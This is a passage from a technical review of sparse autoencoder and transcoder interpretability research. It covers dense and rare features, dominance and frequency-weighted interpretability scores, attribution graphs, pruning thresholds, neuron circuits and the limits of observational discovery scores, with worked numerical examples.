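Meaningful-word features fire mainly on nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Individual parts of speech often predicted the firing poorly, but the combined group reached a score of about 0.8 for many dense features in the early layers. Meaningful-word features were often only moderately dense. The early layers had extra features just above densities of 5% and 10%, but not above 20%. Sun and colleagues attribute the excess to variation in SAE training.

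Principal-component features are dense features that rebuild directions in which activations vary most. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop abstract, had linked dense features to such directions in general. In the fuller study, one pair consistently rebuilt most of the top direction, but the other dense features were only weakly related to it, or even to the top five, so most dense features do not just rebuild these directions. Changing the dictionary's size or L0 neither removed the features for the top direction nor added many more. These features were mostly uninterpretable.

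Across all layers, the six classes account for less than half of the dense features. Sun and colleagues chose somewhat arbitrary cutoffs as reasonable values for illustration, and a few features passed two tests at once. The interpretive work covers one model, one SAE design, and one dictionary size and sparsity level per layer.

### The densest features of a large transcoder

Chen and Batson at Anthropic ran a smaller check on a different kind of dictionary, the 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder used in the company's published circuit studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They inspected the ten densest features and found plausible interpretations for six. Many concerned tokenisation or grammar. The densest responded to content words, and others responded to newlines, commas, places where a sentence was unlikely to end, and places where a sentence or clause might end. Chen and Batson presented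 the result informally, as something a colleague might share at a lab meeting, and they read the features' activations without testing what the features do.

No two of the ten features formed an opposite pair. The two closest to opposite in meaning, for unlikely and possible sentence endings, had a similarity of only −0.14. The features for content words, newlines and commas pointed partly the same way, with similarities of about 0.5. This is consistent with the SAE results because a transcoder has a different task. An SAE has to rebuild a quantity that is already in the activations, so it must cover both ends of the quantity's range. A transcoder models what the layer does with the quantity, so an opposite pair would be useful only if the layer had opposite effects at the two ends of the range, which there is no general reason to expect.

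Chen and Batson were surprised to find interpretable dense features in such a large dictionary, where one might expect them to have split into sparser ones. The optimality theory partly explains this for SAEs. A quantity that varies along a single line never needs more than two features, so a bigger dictionary gains nothing by splitting it. But for data in many dimensions, the same theory predicts that features keep splitting as the dictionary grows. With enough features, the optimal code gives each token a single feature in the direction of its activation vector, and shared dense features disappear. Real dictionaries appear to be far from that limit.

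### Feature or artefact

Dense features are more than training noise. Removing their subspace prevents new dense features from forming, and removing some of them changes the model's predictions in a specific way. Researchers still dispute whether a dictionary of sparse features is a sensible way to describe this part of the activations.

In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues argue that activations contain a dense component with few dimensions, which matters to the model's computation but does not suit sparse representation. They hypothesise that this component is a major source of dense features. To test this, they placed a small linear channel beside the SAE to absorb it. The hypothesis fits the retraining experiment, which also traced the density to the model's activations. If it is right, many dense features exist because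 an ordinary SAE has no other way to represent this component. Dorrell likewise treats dense features as a result of applying SAEs to data that violate their sparsity assumption. Sun and colleagues view dense features more favourably and object to training penalties that suppress them, but they also call for methods that can find non-sparse features.

They caution that some dense features may be noisy mixtures of many sparse concepts, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to tell these from truly dense ones. They add that the retraining experiment does not distinguish the two, because removing a direction also removes any mixture along it.

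The other caveat is that the dense features may span the right subspace but divide it arbitrarily. The sparsity penalty discourages this for rare concepts, because a feature that mixed two of them would require extra activity to correct it whenever only one was present. But when two quantities are both present on nearly every token, two features fire under either division, so training does little to favor the one the model uses. A feature that seems to track both sentence and paragraph position might be such a mixture. Arbitrary division would also explain why the individual dense features changed between random starting points while their subspace did not.

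### Reading a high score on a dense feature

A high attribution score on a dense feature can reflect a real effect that is the same across a wide range of prompts. For example, a last-layer SAE feature that makes tokens beginning with S more likely would score high on the question where "Sacramento" is the right answer and "Albany" the wrong one. It would score just as high on other questions where only the right answer begins with S. The feature helps produce the answer, but the facts about Kobe Bryant and California are represented in earlier layers.

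Entropy features can score highly without favouring either answer. Suppose the part of the activation vector that affects the logits has length 3, and a nullspace feature adds a perpendicular part of length 4, making the total length 5. Ablating the feature reduces the length to 3, so normalisation scales up what remains by a factor of 5/3, and a logit difference of 3 becomes 5. The feature therefore has an effect of −2 on the difference, although it contains no information about which token is right. It would also shrink the difference on any other prompt where the two logits differ. An attribution method that holds the scaling factor fixed would give it a score near zero.

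The usual zero baseline also means something different for paired features. In the example with values from 0 to 4, ablating the active feature on a token with the value 4 resets the value to the constant, 2, rather than 0. The score measures how far the quantity is from its median, so a zero baseline inflates it less than it inflates the score of an unpaired feature that is always on. But if the quantity moves from 1 on one prompt to 3 on another, one feature switches off and its partner switches on, so a list of differences would show two entries for one change.

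The arbitrary division of the subspace has the largest effect on a ranking. Suppose the model uses two dense quantities, with values 3 and 1 on the current token and gradients of 1 and −1. An SAE that happens to learn these two quantities as features gives them attributions of 3 and −1. Another SAE might instead learn their sum and difference, each divided by √2 to keep the directions at unit length.

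| | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quantity | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Second quantity | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Scaled sum | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaled difference | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

The first SAE has a dense feature with a score of 3, and the second has none above 2. Each pair of features has a total score of 2 because attribution is linear and both pairs rebuild the same vector. So when several dense features share a subspace, their combined score is more trustworthy than their individual ranks, and a label for one of them may describe a direction that another training run would not produce.

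## Surveys of whole dictionaries: how much common features carry and how well they can be interpreted

Dense features affect a ranking more if they supply a large share of the activation on each token. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured this share in more than 600 SAEs, most of them for small language models. They call it dominance, and define it for feature $i$ on input $x$ as

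$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three features fire on a token with activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 60%, 30% and 10%.

### The share of activation that common features carry

In the median SAE, the ten most frequent features carried 7.8% of the activation on an input, and the top thirty carried 13.0%. In some SAEs, the top ten alone carried more than 30%. Ten features are 0.06% of a dictionary of 16,384, so 7.8% would be almost 130 times an equal share. Common features are heavily overrepresented, but they supply most of the activation in few SAEs, if any.

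The share tends to be larger in sparser SAEs. Zhang and Wang found that lower L0 went with higher dominance in every family of SAEs they examined, and in 17 of 18 combinations of design and dictionary size for GPT-2 small. They ask whether stronger sparsity splits features more finely, or mostly suppresses the weaker ones and concentrates activation in a few. Some of the effect is arithmetic. If ten features fire on every token and all active features are equally strong, the ten carry 10% of the activation at an L0 of 100 and 20% at an L0 of 50. So a researcher who picks a sparser SAE to get a shorter list of active features may find that common features make up more of that list.

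Zhang and Wang compare features across a dictionary by averaging each feature's dominance over all tokens. This average scales with the feature's density, as an average effect does, so ranking features by mean dominance has the same frequency bias.

Dominance also doesn't measure how much a feature changes the output, because it leaves out the gradient. Suppose only two features fire on a token, a dense one with an activation of 6 and a gradient of 0.01, and a rare one with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.5. The dense feature has a dominance of 86%, but its attribution is 0.06, compared with 0.5 for the rare one. Dominance depends on scale as well. Doubling the length of a feature's direction and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the feature's dominance, so the comparison is fair only if all directions have the same length.

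Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support. They acknowledge elsewhere that a feature's causal effect also depends on whether later layers use it, which only interventions can test.

### How interpretable dominant features are

Researchers usually score a feature's interpretability in two steps. First, a language model, the explainer, reads texts on which the feature fires strongly and writes a short description of the feature. Then a second model, the judge, uses the description to predict the feature's activation on new texts. The score measures how accurate the predictions are.

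Testing a feature's description on a random sample of texts works badly for very rare and very common features. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither. If the description mentions only Socrates, the judge correctly predicts that the feature never fires in the sample, so the description gets a perfect score even though it misses half of what the feature does. For a feature that fires on nearly every token, the sample contains no negative examples, so it cannot show that a description is too broad.

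Their alternative, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), sorts features by mean dominance, divides them into four quarters and samples 20 features from each. For each feature, DAME gives the explainer the 20 texts with the highest activations. The judge then has to rank three other texts, one each with high, middle and low activation for that feature. The score is the share of questions with a perfectly correct order, and guessing would give 17%. Because each question covers the feature's own range of activations, the test is as fair to rare features as to common ones, provided there are enough examples. DAME uses dominance only to sample features, not to score them.

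The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was small and varied with the SAE's design, mainly the rule or penalty that keeps it sparse.

| SAE design | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Most dominant quarter minus the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 69.9% | −5.9 points |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.6% | −5.1 |
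| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 66.5% | −4.0 |
| P-annealing | 67.1% | 72.3% | −3.2 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | 62.1% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8% | 60.6% | +1.7 |

The differences for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs were not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suspect that their settings gave these two designs too high an L0 for the effect to appear. They also trained SAEs on artificial data with 128 known concepts, controlling the sparsity and using no language model as a judge. In this test, 71 of the 105 SAEs showed a significant deficit, including all 15 JumpReLU SAEs. On real models, the average deficit persisted when they compared features with similar firing frequencies, so frequency alone does not explain it.

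DAME may still underrate some dense features. Its texts are only 16 tokens long and its descriptions at most 15 words, which is too short to identify a feature that tracks the topic of a passage or the position in a long document. The classes of dense features described earlier show that a feature can track something real without a fixed meaning that fits in a short label.

### Several features for one direction

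Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a feature in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Some of these partners fire in different places, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times in the sample and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Their directions had a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction at prompt positions where neither feature was active raised the logit of the token "aim", by an average of 0.56 for the first and 0.61 for the second. The two features had much the same effect on the model, even though their activating texts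 suggest different labels. A search for near-copies that requires both the encoder vectors and the directions to match would miss this pair, because their encoder vectors had a similarity of only 0.21.

Sharding can lower a common direction's rank. If a direction contributes 0.006 to an average score and three features share it equally, each scores 0.002 and may miss a cutoff that a single feature would have passed. If all three pass, the shortlist includes the same direction three times.

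### Weighting interpretability by frequency

A dictionary's overall interpretability depends on how one averages over its features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*, recommend reporting a frequency-weighted average alongside the usual one. If $s_i$ is the interpretability score of feature $i$, $p_i$ its density and $M$ the number of features, the two averages are

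$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sum_i p_i\,s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The first is the expected score of a feature picked at random from the dictionary. The second is the expected score of a firing picked at random, which is closer to what a researcher sees when looking at the active features on a typical prompt.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the difference with a deliberately bad dictionary. Nearly all of its features detect specific pairs of adjacent tokens, which makes them easy to interpret. The few remaining features reconstruct everything else and are uninterpretable. Suppose the dictionary has 98,000 pair detectors that each score 1 and 2,000 other features that each score 0. If one pair detector and all 2,000 others fire on every token, the ordinary average is 0.98 and the weighted average is about 0.0005. The ordinary average makes the dictionary look excellent,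 although 2,000 of the 2,001 features that fire on each token are uninterpretable.

The choice of average also mattered for real SAEs. Smith and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages fell for nearly all types of SAE as L0 rose, meaning the SAEs became less interpretable. When they grouped features by frequency in two types of SAE, the more frequent features were less interpretable at every level of sparsity. This agrees with the DAME results, although some frequent features were still interpretable.

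Weighting interpretability scores by how often features fire makes rare features almost irrelevant to the average. In a dictionary with an L0 of 100, a feature that fires on 40% of tokens gets 0.4% of the total weight, while one that fires on one token in a million gets 0.000001%. The second feature could be completely misleading without noticeably changing the average. The weighted score is a good measure of how well a dictionary explains typical text, but researchers cannot use it to decide whether to trust a rare feature for a dangerous behaviour. A separate score for each range of firing frequencies would keep both kinds of information.

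### Rare features that evaluations leave out

Evaluating a feature requires examples of it firing, and there may not be enough for a rare feature. In earlier work, Smith and colleagues sampled features uniformly but left out those below a frequency cutoff because they had too little data on them. Such cutoffs are reasonable, but the published average then describes only the features above the cutoff.

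In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied sensitivity, or how reliably a feature fires on texts similar to those that activated it before. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating texts, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They report that they included only features with at least 15 activating samples in 2 million tokens, or about one token in 133,000. A feature that fires on one token in a million would be expected to fire only twice in that sample.

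Because Tian and colleagues had shortened the examples to about ten tokens on either side of the activating token, they applied a second filter, keeping a feature only if at least 90% of its shortened examples still activated it. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, this filter excluded 51% of the features in dictionaries of 65,000 and 79% in dictionaries of a million. The shortening caused these large losses. The frequency requirement seems to have removed a much smaller share, since between about 2,280 and 2,440 of the initial 2,500 features per dictionary reached the second filter. The published results thus describe a minority of features in the largest dictionaries, mostly those that need little context.

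Among the features that passed in one SAE with a million features, sensitivity was almost unrelated to frequency (correlation −0.06), so the rarer ones were no less reliable. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation misses potentially important rare features, so we cannot extend this result to them.

Low sensitivity can also make a concept look rarer than it is. If a feature fires on half of the texts that express its concept, its density is about half the concept's frequency. Its average score is also about half what it would be if the feature fired on all of those texts, assuming the effect per firing stays the same. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in the dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of a million. Even among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

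DAME has a much stricter frequency filter. A feature must fire in at least 80 of the sampled texts, and a typical run samples 1,600 texts of 16 tokens each.

| Evaluation | Requirement | Approximate minimum density |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 15 activating samples in 2 million tokens | One token in 133,000 |
| Zhang and Wang (DAME) | Firing in 80 of 1,600 short texts | One token in 320 |

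Even the least dominant quarter in the DAME results therefore consists of fairly common features. The average live feature in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet fires on fewer than one token in 40,000, so it would probably not appear in a typical DAME sample. The finding that dominant features are harder to interpret compares only common features with each other, and it does not establish how interpretable rare ones are.

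Larger samples would help, but collecting them for rare features takes a lot of text. If a feature fires on one token in a million, collecting 15 examples takes about 15 million tokens of ordinary text, and collecting 80 takes about 80 million. Searching text likely to contain the concept would require fewer tokens, but the researcher would have to know what to look for.

### Are rare features less reliable?

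Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* that rare features survive weight pruning better than frequent ones. Weight pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. They trained SAEs on three small models before and after pruning. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the other SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their directions. They used two pruning methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also takes into account how strongly each weight's input is usually active.

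| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% of weights | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude, 30% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, the rank correlation between frequency and survival was −1.0, so survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features depend on weights that serve many purposes, so pruning is more likely to disrupt them.

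A dense feature may also lack a match, even when the model still contains the same information, because SAEs can divide the subspace of dense features in many ways. The random starting point of training may matter even more. SAEs trained on the same model from different starting points shared only 1% to 4% of their features, while SAEs for an original and a lightly pruned model often shared more than half. This would be strange unless the SAEs for the original and pruned models shared a starting point. If they did, rare features could match because they received few updates in training and stayed close to where they began.

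The study also found that survival did not predict a feature's effect on the output. Ablating the 100 best-matched features changed the model's predictions about as much as ablating the 100 worst-matched, with a difference of at most 1.2%. But this test replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, minus one feature, and compared the result with the original output. The measured change therefore included the whole reconstruction error, which was large in these SAEs and may have hidden any difference between the two groups. The pruning results are evidence against the idea that rare features are especially fragile, but only weak evidence that they are faithful to the model.

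Rare and common features can also be compared through absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its role. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that fires on 95% of them but misses an arbitrary 5%. Training rewards absorption because using one feature instead of two leaves more room under the sparsity limit. On the word "short", for example, a single feature can represent both the word and its initial S.

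*A is for Absorption* (2024) introduced first-letter tests for the problem, comparing SAE features with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to read the first letter from the model's activations. No SAE matched the probes. In one case, the first-letter feature did not activate, while a more specific feature carried the first-letter information and affected the output. A rare feature can therefore correctly receive a high attribution for information that a common feature usually carries, and the rare feature's label may not include that information.

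Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, checked whether absorption depends on frequency, using the features for all 26 letters in one SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The features for the rare letters Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, similar to or lower than those for common letters such as C and S. Across the alphabet, absorption rose slightly with frequency. The rank correlation of 0.40 was just statistically significant (p = 0.041), but the ordinary correlation of 0.30 was not (p = 0.135). The test did not include very rare features, since even Q begins far more than one token in a million.

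## Intervention tests: attribution and circuits on single prompts

A feature that rarely fires elsewhere does not get a lower attribution on a single token for that reason. Common features can still exclude it from an explanation by taking most of the available places, and a task with many prompts reintroduces averaging. Whether the rare feature is excluded depends on how a method turns scores into a short graph or circuit. Interventions then test whether the selected features have the effects their scores predict.

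### From links to influence

To build an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's neuron blocks with transcoder features and error nodes, which together reproduce the model's output on the prompt exactly. They also fix the attention patterns, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token, and the factors that normalise the activations at their values on the prompt. The input to each feature is then the sum of the links leading into it.

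Some features get little or no credit at this step, regardless of their density. Entropy features would get only weak links to the output, since they act mainly through normalisation. A feature that matters because it directs attention gets no credit for that role. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has minimal influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it contributes mainly by affecting attention.

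Many features affect the output only through other features, so a ranking has to count indirect paths. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every link and divide it by the total for all links into the same node, so that the shares add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, $A^2$ covers all two-step paths, $A^3$ covers all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

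A node's influence is its entry in $B$ for the output. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, the influence is an average weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the output has incoming links of 6 from feature P, −5 from feature Q and 2 from feature S. By absolute value, their shares of the direct influence are 46%, 38% and 15%. If a rare feature R supplies half of S's input, R's influence is half of 15%, or about 8%. P and Q together hold 85% of the direct influence, yet they nearly cancel, adding only 1 to a total of 3. Two dense features that nearly cancel on every prompt could therefore hold much of a graph's influence while having little net effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative links to zero as an alternative, which here would give P 75% and S 25%.

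In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, the influence score was a much better predictor than direct links or activation strength of how ablating a feature affects the output. For pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. Agreement was weaker for the replacement model as a whole. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement model and the real model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

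### Pruning by cumulative influence

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until their combined share of influence reaches a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues published the results for one acronym prompt at four thresholds. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, and it counts pruned nodes as errors.

| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
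|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Under a cumulative threshold, whether a node stays in the graph depends on the influence of the other nodes. Suppose ten common features each have 7% of the influence on a prompt, a rare feature has 4%, and many small nodes share the remaining 26%. At a threshold of 0.7, the ten common features reach the threshold exactly, and the rare feature drops out although it ranks eleventh. At the default of 0.8, it stays. If two more common features had 5% each, the twelve common features would reach 80%, and the rare feature would drop out at the default too.

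The threshold rule doesn't depend on how often a feature fires, so ten rare features with 7% of the influence each would have the same effect. But common features recur across prompts. If the same ten hold 70% of the influence on every prompt, a researcher who uses the 0.7 threshold gets the same ten nodes each time and never sees what differs between prompts. With those ten set aside, the rare feature's 4% is 13% of the remaining 30%, which would probably make it one of the first things to examine.

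Judging by the published counts, such extreme crowding probably did not occur on the acronym prompt. At the 0.7 threshold, 27 nodes shared about 70% of the influence, an average of 2.6% each. The weakest of them cannot have had more than the average, so a feature with 4% would have been in the graph. By the same reasoning, the cutoff at the default threshold was roughly 1.5% or lower. The 209 nodes in the largest graph but not the smallest averaged about 0.12% each. This is a single prompt, and the table lists node counts but not densities, so it cannot show whether the removed nodes were rarer than the ones that stayed.

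A concept can also crowd a graph by passing through several similar features, since each one counts as a separate node. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path through seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at layer 1.

People then shorten the graph further, tending to favour specific features over general ones. Ameisen and colleagues often leave "boring" but necessary features out of their simplified diagrams, such as those for "this is a math problem" on addition prompts. They deliberately do not measure how well these diagrams account for the output. They suggest a more principled method, in which one ignores the features present on every prompt in a family of related prompts. This would remove features that are common within the task, even if they are rare in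 general text.

### When error nodes hide the cause

The cause of a behaviour can be missing from an attribution graph even when no common feature has displaced it. In April 2025, Anthropic described a graph for a case where the model refused a request about a bomb. Error nodes, not dense features, hid the cause.

A researcher tracing the output backwards has to stop at an error node because it has no incoming links. The researcher can see that the node had a large influence, but not what produced it. The node also has no label or set of activating texts. Hiding the graph's dense features would make the graph smaller without revealing anything about the error.

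Error nodes are rarely negligible. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and their largest for a small 18-layer model had 11.5%. They also report a replacement score, the share of the output's influence that traces back through features to the input tokens. In one example graph, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

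The error nodes may contain some rare concepts, since learning features for them does little to reduce a dictionary's training loss. A researcher can recover a pruned feature by raising the threshold, but a concept that the dictionary never learned stays in the error node at any threshold. Both problems lower the completeness score in the same way, so a researcher can't tell from a low score alone which one a graph has.

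### Weights that hold across prompts

The strength of the link between two features in a graph is the first feature's activation times a weight. For direct connections the weight is the same on every prompt, so one could map the features' interactions once, without choosing prompts. But Ameisen and colleagues found that these global weights are often harder to interpret than the graphs for single prompts, because of interference. A large weight can connect two features that never fire together, and such a weight has no effect.

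One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source feature is when the target feature is active. If $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of source and target, $w$ is the weight, and a bar denotes an average over tokens, the adjusted weight is

$$w \times \frac{\overline{a_s a_t}}{\overline{a_t}}$$

If every feature's activation is either 0 or 1, the multiplier is the probability that the source is active when the target is.

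| Source density | Target density | How they fire | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | Never together | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | Always together | 1 |
| 40% | 0.1% | Independently | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 40% | Target always fires when the source does | 0.0025 |

The adjustment removes the spurious weight in the first row and fully preserves the link between two rare features that fire together. Without the division by $\overline{a_t}$, the multiplier for that pair would be 0.001. However, the link from a rare source to a common target still loses almost all its weight, as the last row shows, even if the source drives the target every time the source fires. The adjusted weight measures how much the source contributes to the target's usual activity, and most of that activity occurs when the source is off.

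Another remedy is to restrict the map to a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues used all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that fired on at least ten of these prompts. Most of the remaining links were interpretable. The cutoff would keep a feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, which would fire on 200 prompts, but would drop a feature that responded only to 36 + 59, in either order, because it would fire on just two. The cutoff depends on how often a feature fires on addition prompts rather than in general text, and it excludes rare features without checking their effects.

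### Sparse circuits among neurons that are always on

A circuit for a whole task raises a different question from a graph for one prompt, because it has to work across many inputs. Marks and colleagues test their sparse feature circuits by ablating everything outside them. Let $m(M)$ be the output measure for the full model, $m(C)$ the measure when only the circuit $C$ keeps its activations and all other nodes take their average values, and $m(\varnothing)$ the measure when every node takes its average. Then

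$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the three measures are 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 75%.

This test can expose a missing rare feature because the feature's average activation is close to zero, so mean ablation switches it off. But faithfulness is averaged over inputs, so a circuit can score well while omitting a feature that matters on only a few of them. If the feature decides the answer on one of 40 test inputs, and the circuit fails completely on that input but works perfectly on the others, faithfulness falls by only about 2.5 percentage points.

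Individual neurons can test whether frequent firing must lead to large attribution. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. The model's activation function outputs zero only when its input is exactly zero, so almost every neuron is at least slightly active on almost every token. If frequent firing alone produced high attribution, any circuit of neurons would have to be very large.

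Arora and colleagues studied tasks that require the right verb form after phrases like "The secretaries near the cars", where "have" is correct rather than "has". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. These neuron circuits were as sparse as circuits made of SAE features, which are inactive most of the time.

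In the same model, one can describe a neuron block by the activations of its neurons or by the output vector they jointly produce. Both descriptions are dense, with nonzero values on practically every token. With a common attribution method, however, circuits of output coordinates needed to be about 100 times as large as circuits of neurons, because attribution was much more concentrated among the neurons.

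Pairing singular and plural sentences helped because activations that are the same in both cancel. When Arora and colleagues used a baseline of zero instead, the neuron circuits were still considerably smaller than circuits in the other representations, but a few always-active neurons became a problem. In case studies on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", twelve neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions. Arora and colleagues excluded them by hand because they are always active and so do not seem to provide useful task-specific information.

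Twelve neurons are about one in 38,000, so constant activity gave very few neurons a persistently high score. Still, the circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons after the exclusion, so adding all twelve would have made them about one in twenty. Arora and colleagues compared circuits by size and faithfulness, not by measured firing frequency, and a neuron with a tiny nonzero activation is hardly "firing" in the usual sense. Their results therefore show that being nonzero everywhere does not guarantee a high attribution, but they did not compare neurons strongly active on 40% of tokens with neurons strongly active on very few.

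The selection rule in these case studies also avoids the crowding in the pruning example. Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the total they were explaining, the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron with 4% is therefore kept no matter how many common neurons have 7%. This rule produces a longer list, from which they picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions. Changing the activation of just one neuron, which fires when a text refers to state capitals, switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

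### Scores that never use an intervention

Many researchers choose features without computing attributions. They look for features whose activations correlate with a behaviour, or whose average activation differs between two groups of prompts, and then steer or ablate those features. Guo and colleagues call these correlations and differences discovery scores, and ask whether they predict the effect of the intervention.

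Observed activations and outputs do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Suppose two prompts produce the activation vectors (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the model's outputs are 0 and 1. The output could equal the first coordinate, the first plus five times the second, or the first minus five times the second. All three rules fit because the second coordinate was zero both times. Steering by adding 0.1 to the second coordinate would leave the output unchanged under the first rule, raise it by 0.5 under the second, and lower it by 0.5 under the third. No correlation, group comparison or other statistic of the observed activations and outputs can decide between these rules.

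Guo and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of possible responses, the data do not determine the size or sign of the effect whenever the average intervention moves the activations in a direction that the observed prompts do not cover. This was usually the case in their experiments. They grouped prompts with the same task, answer and length, and no group had more than eleven prompts, so the prompts in a group varied in at most ten directions out of hundreds or thousands. For the median feature, more than 99.9% of the steering vector's length lay outside those directions. The result limits what researchers can learn from observation alone, but it does not limit interpretability in general, because anyone with access to the model can compute its gradients.

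A perfect correlation can mislead for the same reason. Suppose two coordinates have the same value on every prompt, but only the second affects the output. A regression of the output on the first will find a perfect relationship, even though steering the first alone will do nothing.

Guo and colleagues tested four models, each with one SAE, on eleven tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. They predicted the effect of ablating each selected feature in two ways. The first multiplied the change in activation by the gradient on that prompt, as attribution does. The second used a probe, a regression of the output on how far the final token's activation vector points along the feature's direction.

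| Model | Gradient predicts the right sign | Probe predicts the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe does worse than random guessing because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. It reads only the final token, so it predicts no change on any prompt where the feature is inactive there. In "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for example, the probe misses a feature that fires only on "Turkey". Of the 548 combinations of feature and task with a non-negligible attribution, 213 involved a feature that never fired at the final token on the evaluation prompts. The probe made a non-negligible prediction for 331 of the 548, and the sign of its prediction matched the attribution in 217 of those (66%).

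Without averaging, the probe missed the ablation entirely in 9% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Averaging activations over all positions reduced this to at most 2%, but the averaged probes still exaggerated the effects, and their sign differed from the attribution's in 16% to 54% of cases.

The gradient also filters out features that are strongly active but have little effect. In the Turkey example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature with the top discovery score raised this only to 0.353. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. Attribution predicted both effects closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common the problem is.

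Attribution is also reliable only over a limited range of steering strengths. When they steered by an amount equal to a feature's maximum activation, attribution still predicted the sign of the effect in at least 93% of cases. At five times that amount, its prediction of the average effect was off by more than half of the predicted size for 65% to 74% of the features in their main selection.

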